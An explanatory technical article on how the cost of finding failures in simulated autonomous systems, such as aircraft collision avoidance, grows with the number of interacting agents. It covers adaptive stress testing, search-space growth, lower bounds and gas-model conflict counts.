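# How the cost of finding failures in simulation grows with the number of interacting agents

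## What does a failure search look for, and how is its cost counted?

Failure search tests autonomous systems in simulation before deployment. A search program changes what the other agents in the simulation do until the system fails. An agent is any simulated decision-maker, such as an aircraft, car, drone or language model. The method suits systems whose failures are dangerous to provoke in the real world and too rare to appear in a modest number of ordinary trials. Each added agent gives the search more combinations of actions to try, but may also create new ways for the system to fail, so the cost of the search can rise or fall.

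Collision avoidance software for aircraft was one of the first systems engineers tested this way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software tracks nearby aircraft, predicts whether one is about to come too close, and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. TCAS, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s, follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that its designers optimised beforehand.

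In a test of ACAS X, the software is the system under test, the part whose failures the tester wants to find. The pilots around it may turn, climb or descend freely. A disturbance is a deviation that the search imposes on one agent at one time step, such as a sudden descent by another pilot. A failure is an event that the tester specifies in advance. Aviation uses the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A run is one simulated encounter from start to end, lasting *T* time steps. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X in runs of at most 50 one-second steps.

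Almost any avoidance system will fail if the other pilot tries hard enough to cause a collision, so the tester also needs to know how pilots usually behave. The nominal distribution describes how likely disturbances are in ordinary operation. For American airspace, engineers fitted it to nine months of radar tracks. One statistical network generates the starting positions and speeds, and another models how the motion changes from one moment to the next. The failure probability, *p*, is the chance that a run under this distribution ends in failure. Katz and colleagues note that if *p* is 10⁻⁹, a tester who simply samples encounters must simulate billions of them to estimate *p* reliably.

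### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a learner chooses the disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents the method as a loop between the learner and a simulator. At time step *t*, the simulator is in a state *sₜ*, which holds the position, speed and heading of every aircraft and any data the avoidance software has stored. The learner picks a disturbance *xₜ*. The simulator applies it, runs the avoidance software, and moves to the next state. It returns the probability of the disturbance under the nominal distribution, Pr(*xₜ* | *sₜ*), and a flag that shows whether a failure has occurred. The loop repeats until a failure occurs or time runs out.

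The learner's goal comes entirely from the reward. In the version of Lee and colleagues it has these cases:

- A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed reward of zero or more.
- A run that ends without a failure earns a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.
- Every step before the end earns log Pr(*xₜ* | *sₜ*).

The logarithm is there because the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and a reinforcement learner maximises sums of rewards.

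Suppose that each second a pilot flies on undisturbed with probability 0.98, climbs suddenly with probability 0.01, or dives suddenly with probability 0.01. Over ten seconds, a run that reaches a failure with one sudden manoeuvre scores about −4.8, if the failure earns zero. A run that needs two scores about −9.4, so the learner favours the first. A quiet run in which the aircraft miss by 2,000 feet scores about −2,000, far below both. But if the tester had measured the miss distance in nautical miles, the same harmless run would score about −0.5, higher than either failure. Lee and colleagues say that, in general, the gap between the reward for failure and the penalty for a miss must be large enough that the learner puts finding any failure ahead of finding a likely one.

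For the learning, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. Each run starts at the root and chooses branches by their estimated reward plus a bonus for those that earlier runs have seldom visited. When the run reaches a point outside the tree, the search adds a node there and completes the run with random disturbances. It then uses the total reward to update the estimates along the path. Because the possible disturbances are practically endless, the search also limits how quickly new ones are added to a node, so that it retries old ones often enough to estimate their rewards.

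The ACAS X prototype came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could neither read nor set that state. Lee and colleagues instead had the search choose only the seed of the random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it from the beginning. One seed fixes the random commands of all the pilots, so the search code can stay the same when a tester adds aircraft, although the share of seeds that lead toward a failure may well change.

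The alternative to a tree is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps the current situation to a disturbance. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained one to steer ships towards a vessel with its own avoidance system. Their simulator also exposes only part of its state, so they gave the network a memory of past observations. They chose a policy over a tree because they wanted to reuse it in new traffic situations and against new versions of the avoidance system.

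### Three tasks with different costs

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for a tester. Falsification is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failing sequence with the highest probability under the nominal distribution. Failure probability estimation is the estimation of *p*, the total probability of all failing sequences. Adaptive stress testing addresses most-likely failure analysis and also performs falsification in the process. To estimate *p*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post recommends importance sampling, which draws runs from a distribution where failures are more common and then reweights the results to recover the nominal probability.

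Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of each other failure, but not on their sum. If a million different sequences lead to failure and each has probability 10⁻¹², then the total probability of failure, *p*, is 10⁻⁶, a million times that of the most likely sequence. More agents generally mean more sequences, so this gap could widen as agents are added. The bound also holds only if the search found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can settle on a local one. With continuous disturbances, the search returns a probability density, which can rank failures but is not the probability that any of them will happen.

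Finding one failure can take far fewer runs than estimating the failure probability *p*. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, and counted a fall as a failure. There were no other agents, so the comparison is easy to interpret. Under random testing, a typical version of the humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues then trained a predictor of falls on data from earlier, clumsier versions and used it to choose the starting postures. The median number of runs to a first fall dropped to 33. Estimating *p* to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, still took 15,000 runs with the predictor, compared with 510,000 without it.

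Under random testing, the estimate took roughly five times as many runs as the first failure, and under guided testing roughly 450 times as many. Guidance helped with both tasks, but far more with the easier one, finding a first failure, because a search for any failure can keep returning to the most promising starting posture. An estimator has to sample every kind of failure in due proportion, and neglecting any kind makes the estimate inaccurate.

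This is why the costs of the three tasks may grow at different rates as agents are added. Adding an aircraft that can collide in a new way makes a first failure easier to find, but it also gives the estimator another kind of failure to cover. A search for the most likely failure has another candidate to compare, and it has no obvious stopping point because a more likely failure might still turn up. Lee and colleagues set a fixed budget of 2,000 runs for each starting encounter of two aircraft and 1,000 for each encounter of three.

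### The four costs

People who call a failure search expensive may have any of four quantities in mind.

The size of the search space is the number of different disturbance sequences the search could try. Each agent has *a* options at each time step, including "no disturbance". A joint disturbance is one option for each agent the search controls, so a search that controls *m* agents has *aᵐ* joint disturbances to choose from at each step. Corso and colleagues stress that the space also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

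The number of runs is how many simulated episodes the search uses before it has what the tester wanted. The cost per run is the computing time of one episode. Lee and colleagues calculate it as the time to reset the simulator plus the number of steps times the time per step. The time per step normally rises with the number of agents, whether or not they are disturbed, because the simulator has to move all of them. In the aircraft simulator, each aircraft has its own sensors, avoidance software and pilot. If the simulator also checks the distance between every pair, thirty aircraft require 435 checks per step.

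Training cost is whatever the tester spends on teaching a policy or predictor before the search proper begins, including any runs that the training consumes. The total is then:

total cost = number of runs × cost per run + training cost

The size of the search space affects this sum only through the number of runs, and it does not determine that number by itself. If half of all sequences led to a failure, random choice would take two runs on average to find one, however many sequences there were. If only one sequence did, and there were no clues to which, the search would have to try about half of them on average. Real systems fall somewhere between these cases, and knowing the size of the space is not enough to tell where.

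Training time is the easiest thing to leave out of a comparison. In the humanoid experiment, the predictor cut the number of runs to a first failure by a factor of about 3,100. In elapsed time, random testing took 77 hours on average and the guided search took 6 minutes, but training the predictor had taken another 70 minutes. Including training, Uesato and colleagues report a speed-up of 61. Both factors are correct, but "time to first failure" can mean either a number of runs or an amount of computing time, so researchers comparing methods have to specify which they mean.

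Even the 61 excludes the runs that the predictor learned from, which the humanoid's own training had already produced. That training took up to 300,000 runs. An outside tester without access to the records might have to generate comparable data, and could then use more runs than random testing needs to find a first failure. However, a tester only has to train once, so the training time can be spread over many searches. With 70 minutes of training and ten searches of 6 minutes each, the average is 13 minutes a search. If the policy carries over to new situations, as Sitorus and colleagues intend theirs to, the training time is spread further. Tree search needs no separate training, but it starts from scratch at every new encounter.

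### Which number of agents?

A statement such as "the cost grows exponentially with the number of agents" is ambiguous until it says which agents it counts. There are three candidates:

- *n* denotes the total number of agents in a run.
- *m* denotes the number of disturbed agents, the ones that the search may control.
- *k* denotes the interaction order of a failure, the smallest number of agents that must deviate together for that failure to occur.

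Suppose a simulation has thirty aircraft in the same stretch of sky. The search can disturb only two of the pilots, and one of them dives into the path of an airliner that was about to pass safely below. Here *n* is 30, *m* is 2 and *k* is 1. The simulator has to move all thirty aircraft, so the computation per run depends on *n*. The size of the search space depends on *m*. With five options for each of the two pilots, there are 25 joint disturbances per step. Only one pilot has to be disturbed to cause this failure, so a search that disturbed one pilot at a time would also find it.

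If the search disturbs all thirty pilots, the number of joint disturbances per step rises from 25 to about 9 × 10²⁰, but the same collision still needs only one pilot to dive. Thirty separate searches, each disturbing a single pilot, would cover every failure of this kind. If the collision instead required one pilot to drive the airliner into a climb while another blocked the climb from above, *k* would be 2, and no search that disturbs one pilot at a time could find the collision.

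Published tests use different combinations of *n*, *m* and *k*. Lee and colleagues disturbed every pilot, so *m* equals *n*, which was two or three in their encounters. Sitorus and colleagues simulated three ships and disturbed two, so *n* is 3 and *m* is 2. They count a run as a failure if the vessel under test hits at least one of the other two ships. Even so, *k* could be 2, because the vessel's avoidance system can respond to only one ship at a time, and one ship may occupy it while the other hits the vessel. An earlier version of their method, which steered a single ship, found near-collisions but no collisions. Although this does not measure *k*, it hints that some of the failures have *k* = 2.

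A failure can also depend on how many agents are present without depending on how many deviate. Lee and colleagues found encounters in which three aircraft sent one another contradictory coordination messages, and all three then received the same instruction. This requires three aircraft, because the messages pass between pairs and two aircraft cannot produce the contradiction, but it may not require three pilots to misbehave.

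A tester also cannot determine *k* from the outcome of a run. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices among agents rather than from one agent's inability to act well alone, and notes that a tester cannot distinguish the two by a low total reward. If the simulator can reproduce a run, the tester can check directly by replaying the failing run with some of the disturbances removed and looking for the smallest group of agents whose deviations still produce the failure. This takes only a couple of extra runs with two disturbed agents, but with thirty there are about a billion groups to try, unless the tester has reason to start with the small ones.

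## How fast does the number of joint disturbances grow?

If a search controls *m* agents and each agent has *a* options, the search can choose from *aᵐ* joint disturbances at each time step, because each additional agent multiplies the number of combinations by *a*. A run of *T* steps therefore has (*aᵐ*)ᵀ = *aᵐᵀ* possible sequences.

For a sense of scale, take *a* = 7. In Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, this is the number of options for each car: brake or accelerate, mildly or hard, switch the turn signal, change its mind about turning, or drive on undisturbed. With runs of 50 steps, the counts are:

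| Disturbed agents, *m* | Joint disturbances per step, 7ᵐ | Sequences per run, 7⁵⁰ᵐ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.8 × 10⁴² |
| 2 | 49 | 3.2 × 10⁸⁴ |
| 4 | 2,401 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶⁹ |
| 10 | 282,475,249 | 3.5 × 10⁴²² |
| 30 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10¹²⁶⁷ |

Even one agent has far more possible sequences of disturbances than anyone could simulate. Adding an agent increases the number of sequences much more than adding a time step does. With four disturbed agents, one more step multiplies the number by 2,401, while one more agent multiplies it by 1.8 × 10⁴².

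In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) call the growth in joint actions the "curse of multiagents". Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, which they consider already too many for learning methods that need data in proportion to that number. If the disturbances are continuous, such as any acceleration within a range, the count is infinite unless the tester rounds them, and *a* then depends on how fine the rounding is. Rounding twice as finely doubles *a* and multiplies *aᵐ* by 2ᵐ.

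### The effect on tree search

A common selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search, UCT, gives each branch at a node the score

average reward + *C* √(ln *N* / *Nᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the node, *Nᵢ* is the number of times the search has taken branch *i*, and *C* sets how much the search explores. For an untried branch *Nᵢ* is zero, which makes the score infinite. As *Machine Learning Guidance and Proof Certification for Connection Tableaux* (2018) points out, the rule therefore picks an untried branch whenever there is one. The search has to try every branch once before it compares any.

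With four disturbed agents, this takes 2,401 runs for the first time step alone, more than the 2,000 that Lee and colleagues allowed for a whole encounter of two aircraft. With ten agents, it takes about 282 million runs, or nine years at one run per second. During that time the search yields no information about which second step to take, because a tree with more branches than runs only reaches depth one, as *A comparison of Monte Carlo tree search and mathematical optimization* (Bertsimas, Griffith and colleagues, 2014) notes.

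Lee and colleagues use progressive widening, which limits new branches so that the tree can grow deeper. With a typical setting, the number of branches is about half the square root of the number of visits, so a node with 10,000 visits has about 50, few enough for the search to compare properly. This helps when many joint disturbances are about equally good, but does little when the search has to find a particular one. If only one of the 282 million joint disturbances leads towards a failure, a random 50 have about a one in 5.6 million chance of including it.

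Bertsimas and colleagues tested this kind of search on assigning fire crews to burning cells on a grid, a problem with a similar number of options. A typical decision had about 230 million. They gave the search 60 seconds per decision and compared its improvement over random assignment with that of a simple hand-written rule. On a 20 × 20 grid, tree search with progressive widening beat the rule by about 3 percentage points with 4 crews, but fell behind it by about 1 point with 16 crews and 3 points with 32. The search stayed ahead of the rule on a smaller grid, so the number of crews was not the only factor. The experiment suggests that widening only postpones the problem, although it did not involve searching for failures.

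Another remedy is to split each joint choice into a series of individual ones. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023), which plans routes for several robots, gives each agent's choice its own node in the search tree. Four agents with seven options each then produce a tree with four levels and seven branches at each node. There are still 2,401 paths, but the search can start comparing the first agent's options after seven runs. This helps if one agent's choice changes the average result while the others act at random, but not if a failure needs all four choices to be right and three right choices look no better than none.

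Lee and colleagues use random seeds that each fix the commands of all pilots at once, but this does not avoid the growth in combinations either. If each pilot independently dives with probability 0.01 in a given second, one seed in a hundred makes a particular pilot dive in that second, but only one in a hundred million makes four particular pilots dive together.

### A lower bound for the worst case

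On some problems, no method can avoid the exponential growth. Suppose that exactly one of *M* sequences leads to a failure, that the tester has no idea which, and that a run reveals only whether the system passed or failed. Then every method needs at least (*M* + 1)/2 runs on average for at least one possible choice of the failing sequence. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, credits this result to Droste, Jansen and Wegener.

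Place the failing sequence at random, with the same chance for each of the *M* positions, and consider first a method that makes no random choices. Every run before the failure returns the same answer, "pass", so the method has nothing to adapt to. Its choices amount to a list that it could have written down in advance. Repeating a sequence wastes a run, so the best list contains each sequence once. The failing sequence is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, and the average number of runs is

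(1 + 2 + … + *M*)/*M* = (*M* + 1)/2.

A method that makes random choices amounts to picking one of these lists at random. Each list needs at least (*M* + 1)/2 runs on average, so a random choice among them does too. This average is over all positions of the failing sequence, so at least one position must require at least that many runs on average. The step from random positions to a worst position is known as Yao's minimax principle.

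With *M* = *aᵐᵀ*, the bound grows exponentially in the number of disturbed agents. The bound is exact, since trying the sequences in random order without repeats achieves it. Random testing that allows repeats needs *M* runs on average, so in this worst case the best possible method saves only a factor of two. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant colony optimiser can solve such a problem in less than exponential expected time. The same limit applies to adaptive stress testing with any learner.

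### Disturbing only a few agents at a time

A tester can shrink the space by allowing the search to disturb at most *j* agents per step. There are C(*m*, *i*) ways to pick *i* agents out of *m*, and each of them has *a* − 1 options other than "no disturbance". The number of joint disturbances that remain is

1 + C(*m*, 1)(*a* − 1) + C(*m*, 2)(*a* − 1)² + … + C(*m*, *j*)(*a* − 1)ʲ.

If *j* = *m*, the sum is *aᵐ* again. For a fixed *j* it grows only as the *j*-th power of *m*. With seven options per agent:

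| Disturbed agents, *m* | At most 1 per step | At most 2 per step | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 241 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 61 | 1,681 | 282,475,249 |
| 30 | 181 | 15,841 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer disturbed at most one car at a time in a test with five cars, and report that this cut the number of options from 2,401 to 28. The total is 28 instead of 25 because they count "no disturbance" once for each of the four cars that can be disturbed. *Multi-Target Active Object Tracking with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) applies the same limit to *n* cameras with nine options each, which cuts the number of joint options from 9ⁿ to 8*n* + 1. Its search starts from the joint action that a trained network proposes and can change it for at most one camera.

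The limit rules out failures that need more than *j* agents to deviate in the same step, but the search can still find some failures whose interaction order *k* is greater than *j*, because different agents can deviate at different times. Under a limit of one per step, one pilot can still provoke an airliner into climbing and another can move into its path a second later. But if two cars both have to brake hard for three seconds, the search can only alternate between them, and each car gets about half the braking it needs. The limit matters less for disturbances that persist by themselves, such as a wrong turn signal, because the search can set one driver's signal in one step and another's in the next, and both stay on.

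With a limit per step, the number of sequences also still grows with run length. Thirty agents with at most one disturbance per step over 50 steps have 181⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10¹¹², possible sequences. A limit on the whole run is far stricter. If at most two disturbances may occur anywhere in the run, the same formula with *mT* = 1,500 in place of *m* gives about 40 million sequences, which a tester with a fast simulator could try in full. If every disturbance is equally unlikely, trying all the runs with one disturbance before those with two is also a sensible way to look for the most likely failure.

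### Why a huge space can be cheap to search

The lower bound assumes that only one sequence fails and that each run returns only pass or fail. Real tests usually violate at least one of these assumptions, and the number of runs needed can then differ greatly between spaces of the same size. With thirty agents, 50 steps and one failing sequence, a pass-or-fail search needs about 2 × 10¹²⁶⁷ runs on average. If each run returned one of 1,000 distinguishable miss distances, a second lower bound in Doerr's survey, based on how much information a run can provide, would be only about 422 runs. A search is not guaranteed to get near that bound, but the size of the space does not rule it out.

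When failures are common, more than one sequence fails. If *F* of the *M* sequences fail, and they are scattered at random, the list argument gives an average of (*M* + 1)/(*F* + 1) runs, so the average depends mainly on the share of sequences that fail. Suppose a collision occurs whenever two particular cars both brake hard at step ten, whatever the other cars do. With seven options per car, one sequence in 49 contains this combination, so random choice among the options finds it in about 49 runs. This holds for two disturbed cars or thirty, because the number of failing sequences grows in proportion to the total number of sequences. In a real simulator, the other cars may prevent this collision or cause others.

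Runs can reveal near misses, which breaks the assumption that they reveal only pass or fail. The board game Mastermind shows how much this extra information can help. One player hides a code of four pegs in six colours, and the other guesses codes and learns after each guess how many pegs are right. With only pass-or-fail answers, the guesser would need about 650 guesses on average to find one of the 1,296 possible codes. *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (2024) cites a strategy of Knuth's that never needs more than five. For codes with *m* positions and *a* colours, *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) proves that the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to *m* log *a* / log *m* + *a*, even if the guesser only learns how many positions are correct. If each position is an agent and each colour is an option, then for a fixed number of options, the number of guesses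 grows more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

The number of tries a search needs depends on what its feedback measures. In the "combination lock" of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one action at each step continues the run and any other ends it. If the feedback shows how far the run got, the search can solve the first step, then the second, and so on. With joint disturbances as the actions, this takes at most *T* × *aᵐ* tries instead of *aᵐᵀ*. For 50 steps, that is about 120,000 tries with four agents but 14 billion with ten, because feedback on progress over time removes the exponential in *T* but not the one in *m*. Removing that one as well requires feedback that shows when only some of the agents are taking the right action, as in Mastermind.

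The search also has to use feedback as it arrives. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) study searches that launch many runs in parallel and learn from them only between rounds. With *A* actions per step and *ρ* rounds, where *ρ* is less than *T*, the number of runs per round must grow at least in proportion to *A*^(*T*/*ρ*)/*ρ*. Since *A* is *aᵐ* here, each added agent multiplies this lower bound by *a*^(*T*/*ρ*). That factor is larger when a tester saves time by running fewer, larger batches.

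*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested three search methods on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled one pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's measurements. In the easy scenario, average behaviour already led to a collision, and the search was rewarded for bringing the pedestrian closer to the car. Tree search, deep reinforcement learning and Go-Explore all found failures quickly. When the pedestrian started farther away and this reward was removed, deep reinforcement learning found no failures. When the time step was also halved, so that a run had 100 steps instead of 50, tree search found none either.

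The easy scenario had both common failures and useful feedback, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Go-Explore, which stores points from earlier runs and restarts from the promising ones, found failures even in the longest runs without the distance reward. That scenario was therefore hard for two of the methods but far from the lower bound's worst case, in which Go-Explore would have done no better than guessing.

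Feedback can also disappear just before the search reaches a failure. Doerr describes "jump" problems, in which the score counts how many of *m* on-off switches are right, but drops to zero when only a few are still wrong. A simple evolutionary algorithm, which flips switches at random and keeps the better setting, easily reaches the point just before the drop, but then has to correct all the remaining switches in one step. If the last three switches have to flip together, it needs on the order of *m*³ runs, or some 27,000 for thirty switches, compared with about 500 million if the score showed only pass or fail. A miss distance might behave the same way if it shrinks as the first few pilots deviate but a collision still requires three more to deviate at once. If the number that must deviate at once rises in proportion to *m*, the number of runs this simple search needs grows exponentially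 again.

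## Does the first failure come sooner or later when agents are added?

If a tester samples runs at random from the nominal distribution, the number of runs needed to find a first failure depends only on the failure probability, *p*. Let *E* be the average number of runs up to and including the first failure. The tester always does one run, and with probability 1 − *p* it passes and the search starts over. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. Individual searches vary widely around this average. About 37% still have no failure after 1/*p* runs, and about 5% have none after 3/*p*.

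The size of the search space does not appear in this formula. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, draw a similar distinction between the "curse of dimensionality", where the amount of data needed grows with the number of variables, and the "curse of rarity", where it grows because the events of interest become less frequent. For example, a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would drive about 10⁸ miles per fatal crash. Adding an agent always adds variables, but it can make failures either rarer or more common, so the wait for the first failure depends on how *p* changes with the number of agents, *n*.

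### Three models of the failure probability

In the simplest model, any two agents can cause a failure between them. Each pair does so with probability *q* per run, independently of the other pairs. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and a run passes only if every pair does, so

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) ≈ *q* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. With *q* at one in a million, two agents need 1,000,000 runs on average to produce a failure. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and the wait falls to about 36,000 runs. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and it falls to about 2,300. A budget of 2,000 runs, which is what Lee and colleagues allowed for an encounter of two aircraft, would find a failure among thirty agents with probability 58%, compared with 0.2% for two.

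If the pairs are not independent, *q* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is still the average number of failing pairs per run, but *p* can be lower. If pairs fail in groups of five, for example, *p* is a fifth of that average and the wait for the first failure is five times as long.

Adding agents also reduces computing time less than it reduces the number of runs. If the simulator spends most of its time moving the agents, a run with thirty takes 15 times as long as a run with two, so the computing time to a first failure falls by a factor of 29 instead of 435. If it spends most of its time checking the distance between every pair, the computing time does not fall, because about 2,300 runs with 435 checks each require the same million checks as a million runs with one check each.

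Suppose a failure occurs when any *k* agents deviate in the same run, and each agent deviates independently with probability *e*. There are C(*n*, *k*) groups of *k* agents, and all members of a given group deviate with probability *eᵏ*, so *p* is about C(*n*, *k*) · *eᵏ* when this is small. With *e* = 0.01 and *k* = 3, ten agents form 120 trios, which gives *p* ≈ 0.00012 and a wait of about 8,300 runs. The exact average is nearer 8,800, because the estimate counts a run with four deviating agents four times. If only one particular trio can cause the failure, the wait is 1,000,000 runs, and adding agents does not change it.

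At the other extreme, a failure may require every agent to deviate because each one acts as a safeguard. For example, any one of *n* pilots could prevent an accident by reporting a hazard. In this case *p* = *eⁿ*, and with *e* = 0.01 each added agent multiplies the wait by 100.

| What causes a failure | Runs to first failure, *n* = 3 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair fails, *q* = 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 | 22,000 | 2,300 |
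| Any three agents deviate, *e* = 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 8,800 | 300 |
| One particular trio deviates, *e* = 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All agents deviate, *e* = 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

In the second row, the wait gets shorter as agents are added because *k* stays at three while the number of trios grows. If half the agents had to deviate, the wait would grow from about 41 million runs for ten agents to 6 × 10¹⁴ for twenty. Adding two agents would multiply the number of possible groups by less than four, but it would also require one more deviation, which divides the probability that any given group deviates by 100.

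These exponential waits depend heavily on the agents deviating independently. Blom and Bakker (2011), in *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies*, simulated aircraft that keep themselves apart without air traffic controllers by broadcasting their positions and plans to one another. In their model, an aircraft's receiver is out of order with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so eight independent receivers would all be out of order with probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁵. But the shared radio frequency can also be overloaded, with probability 10⁻⁶, and this cuts off the broadcasts for everyone. A failure that required all eight aircraft to lose the broadcasts would take about a million runs to find instead of 10³⁴, and still about a million with thirty aircraft.

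### The gas model of air traffic

Aviation engineers have long used the count of pairs, which they call the gas model because the same count applies to collisions between the molecules of an ideal gas. In *Aircraft density and midair collision*, Alexander (1970) derived the frequency of near mid-air collisions from traffic density for pilots flying under visual rules. In *Aircraft collision models*, Endoh (1982) generalised the gas model beyond simple cases and derived special versions, such as one for overtaking.

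*Mathematical Models for Air Traffic Conflict and Collision Probability Estimation* (Mitici and Blom, 2018) sets out the model's main assumptions. Aircraft positions are independent and uniformly distributed over a volume *B*. Each aircraft has an upright cylinder around it that no other aircraft should enter. As one aircraft moves relative to another, its cylinder sweeps out a tube, and the two come too close if the second aircraft lies inside that tube. The probability of this is the tube's volume divided by *B*.

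Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2018), in *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs*, used this reasoning to predict conflicts. A conflict here is a prediction that two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other in the next five minutes. The chance that a given pair is in conflict is

*q* = (4 *Sₕ* *Sᵥ* *vₕ* + π *Sₕ*² *vᵥ*) · *t* / *B*,

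where *Sₕ* and *Sᵥ* are the horizontal and vertical distances the aircraft should keep, *vₕ* and *vᵥ* are their average relative speeds in each direction, and *t* is the five minutes. The term 4 *Sₕ* *Sᵥ* is the area of the cylinder seen from the side, and π *Sₕ*² is its area seen from above. For aircraft flying at 400 knots in all directions, *vₕ* is 4/π times that speed, or 509 knots.

To test the formula, Sunil and colleagues simulated traffic in a region 300 nautical miles across and 11,700 feet high, with avoidance switched off. Here *q* is about 0.0013, so the formula predicts about two conflicts at any moment for 58 aircraft and about 830 for 1,117. They simulated ten traffic levels in this range, ten times each. The number of conflicts grew quadratically, and the formula needed a correction of only 0.3% to fit the data. When they assigned cruising altitudes by direction of flight,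 so that aircraft at the same level flew roughly the same way, there were fewer conflicts, but the number still grew quadratically.

Jardin (2004), whose models drew on real traffic data, also found that a binomial model represents the expected number of conflicts well when aircraft do not follow fixed routes. Independent pairs of aircraft with equal chances of conflict would produce a binomial distribution.

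The evidence is strong for the number of conflicts, but a conflict is only a predicted loss of separation, and most would not end in a collision even if nobody reacted. The average number of conflicts can also keep growing after *p* has reached its limit of 1. With 830 conflicts at once, practically every run contains at least one, so more aircraft cannot shorten the wait for the first. Collisions are much rarer, so *p* stays close to their average number for longer as aircraft are added. The simulations also provide little evidence about failures that need three or more aircraft, because Sunil and colleagues counted a conflict among four aircraft as up to six separate pairs.

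Real traffic is not uniform either. Sunil, Þórđarson and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models*, changed one property of the traffic at a time and compared the simulated conflicts with the formula for uniform traffic:

| Change to the traffic | Conflicts relative to the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 1.02 |
| Mixed speeds, same average | 1.02 to 1.03 |
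| Most aircraft flying in similar directions | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Uneven use of altitudes | 1.42 to 1.58 |
| A crowded area in the centre | 1.72 to 2.08 |

Conflicts grew quadratically with *n* in every case, so these properties changed only *q*. A twofold error in *q* also matters less than the increase in the number of pairs, which is more than fifteenfold between eight aircraft and thirty. However, the growth stays quadratic only if the traffic pattern stays the same as aircraft are added. If the extra aircraft all fly to the same crowded area, *q* rises with *n* and conflicts grow faster than quadratically.

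### Density, caution and chain reactions

Thirty aircraft in the space that held two are fifteen times as dense. If the tester enlarges the space to keep the density constant, any given pair is less likely to meet, and *q* falls in proportion to 1/*n*. It also matters whose failures count. A tester who is interested in a single aircraft has only *n* − 1 pairs to consider, and Mitici and Blom give the expected number of encounters for that aircraft as proportional to (*n* − 1)/*B*. With *q* again at one in a million for two aircraft, the waits are:

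| Failures that count | Space | Runs, *n* = 2 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between any two aircraft | Fixed volume | 1,000,000 | 36,000 | 2,300 |
| Between any two aircraft | Fixed density | 1,000,000 | 143,000 | 34,000 |
| Of one chosen aircraft | Fixed volume | 1,000,000 | 143,000 | 34,000 |
| Of one chosen aircraft | Fixed density | 1,000,000 | 571,000 | 517,000 |

In the last row, 28 additional aircraft only cut the wait by about half, because most of them are too far away to meet the chosen one. Density can also change while *n* stays the same. Blom and Bakker filled the sky with identical copies of one box containing eight aircraft. An aircraft that left the box on one side re-entered it on the opposite side. They could raise the density by shrinking the box, without simulating more aircraft.

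The gas model also assumes that aircraft keep flying straight even when others are near. But pilots take avoiding action, and drivers may slow down or leave larger gaps in heavy traffic. The value of *q* then depends on *n*. Thirty agents form 435 times as many pairs as two, so the first failure comes later with thirty only if the extra caution makes each pair more than 435 times safer.

Avoidance can greatly reduce the probability of close encounters. In Blom and Bakker's simulations, event probabilities agreed with the gas model when avoidance was switched off. With it switched on, the aircraft planned conflict-free routes up to 15 minutes ahead and broadcast them to one another. In random traffic at three and six times the density of a busy European sector in 2005, the simulations then recorded no miss distance below 2 nautical miles. Blom and Bakker still expected equipment faults to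 cause closer encounters, but at a rate too low for their search to measure. The result rules out using the gas model's value of *q* for aircraft that avoid each other, but it doesn't show how the probability of a collision grows with traffic.

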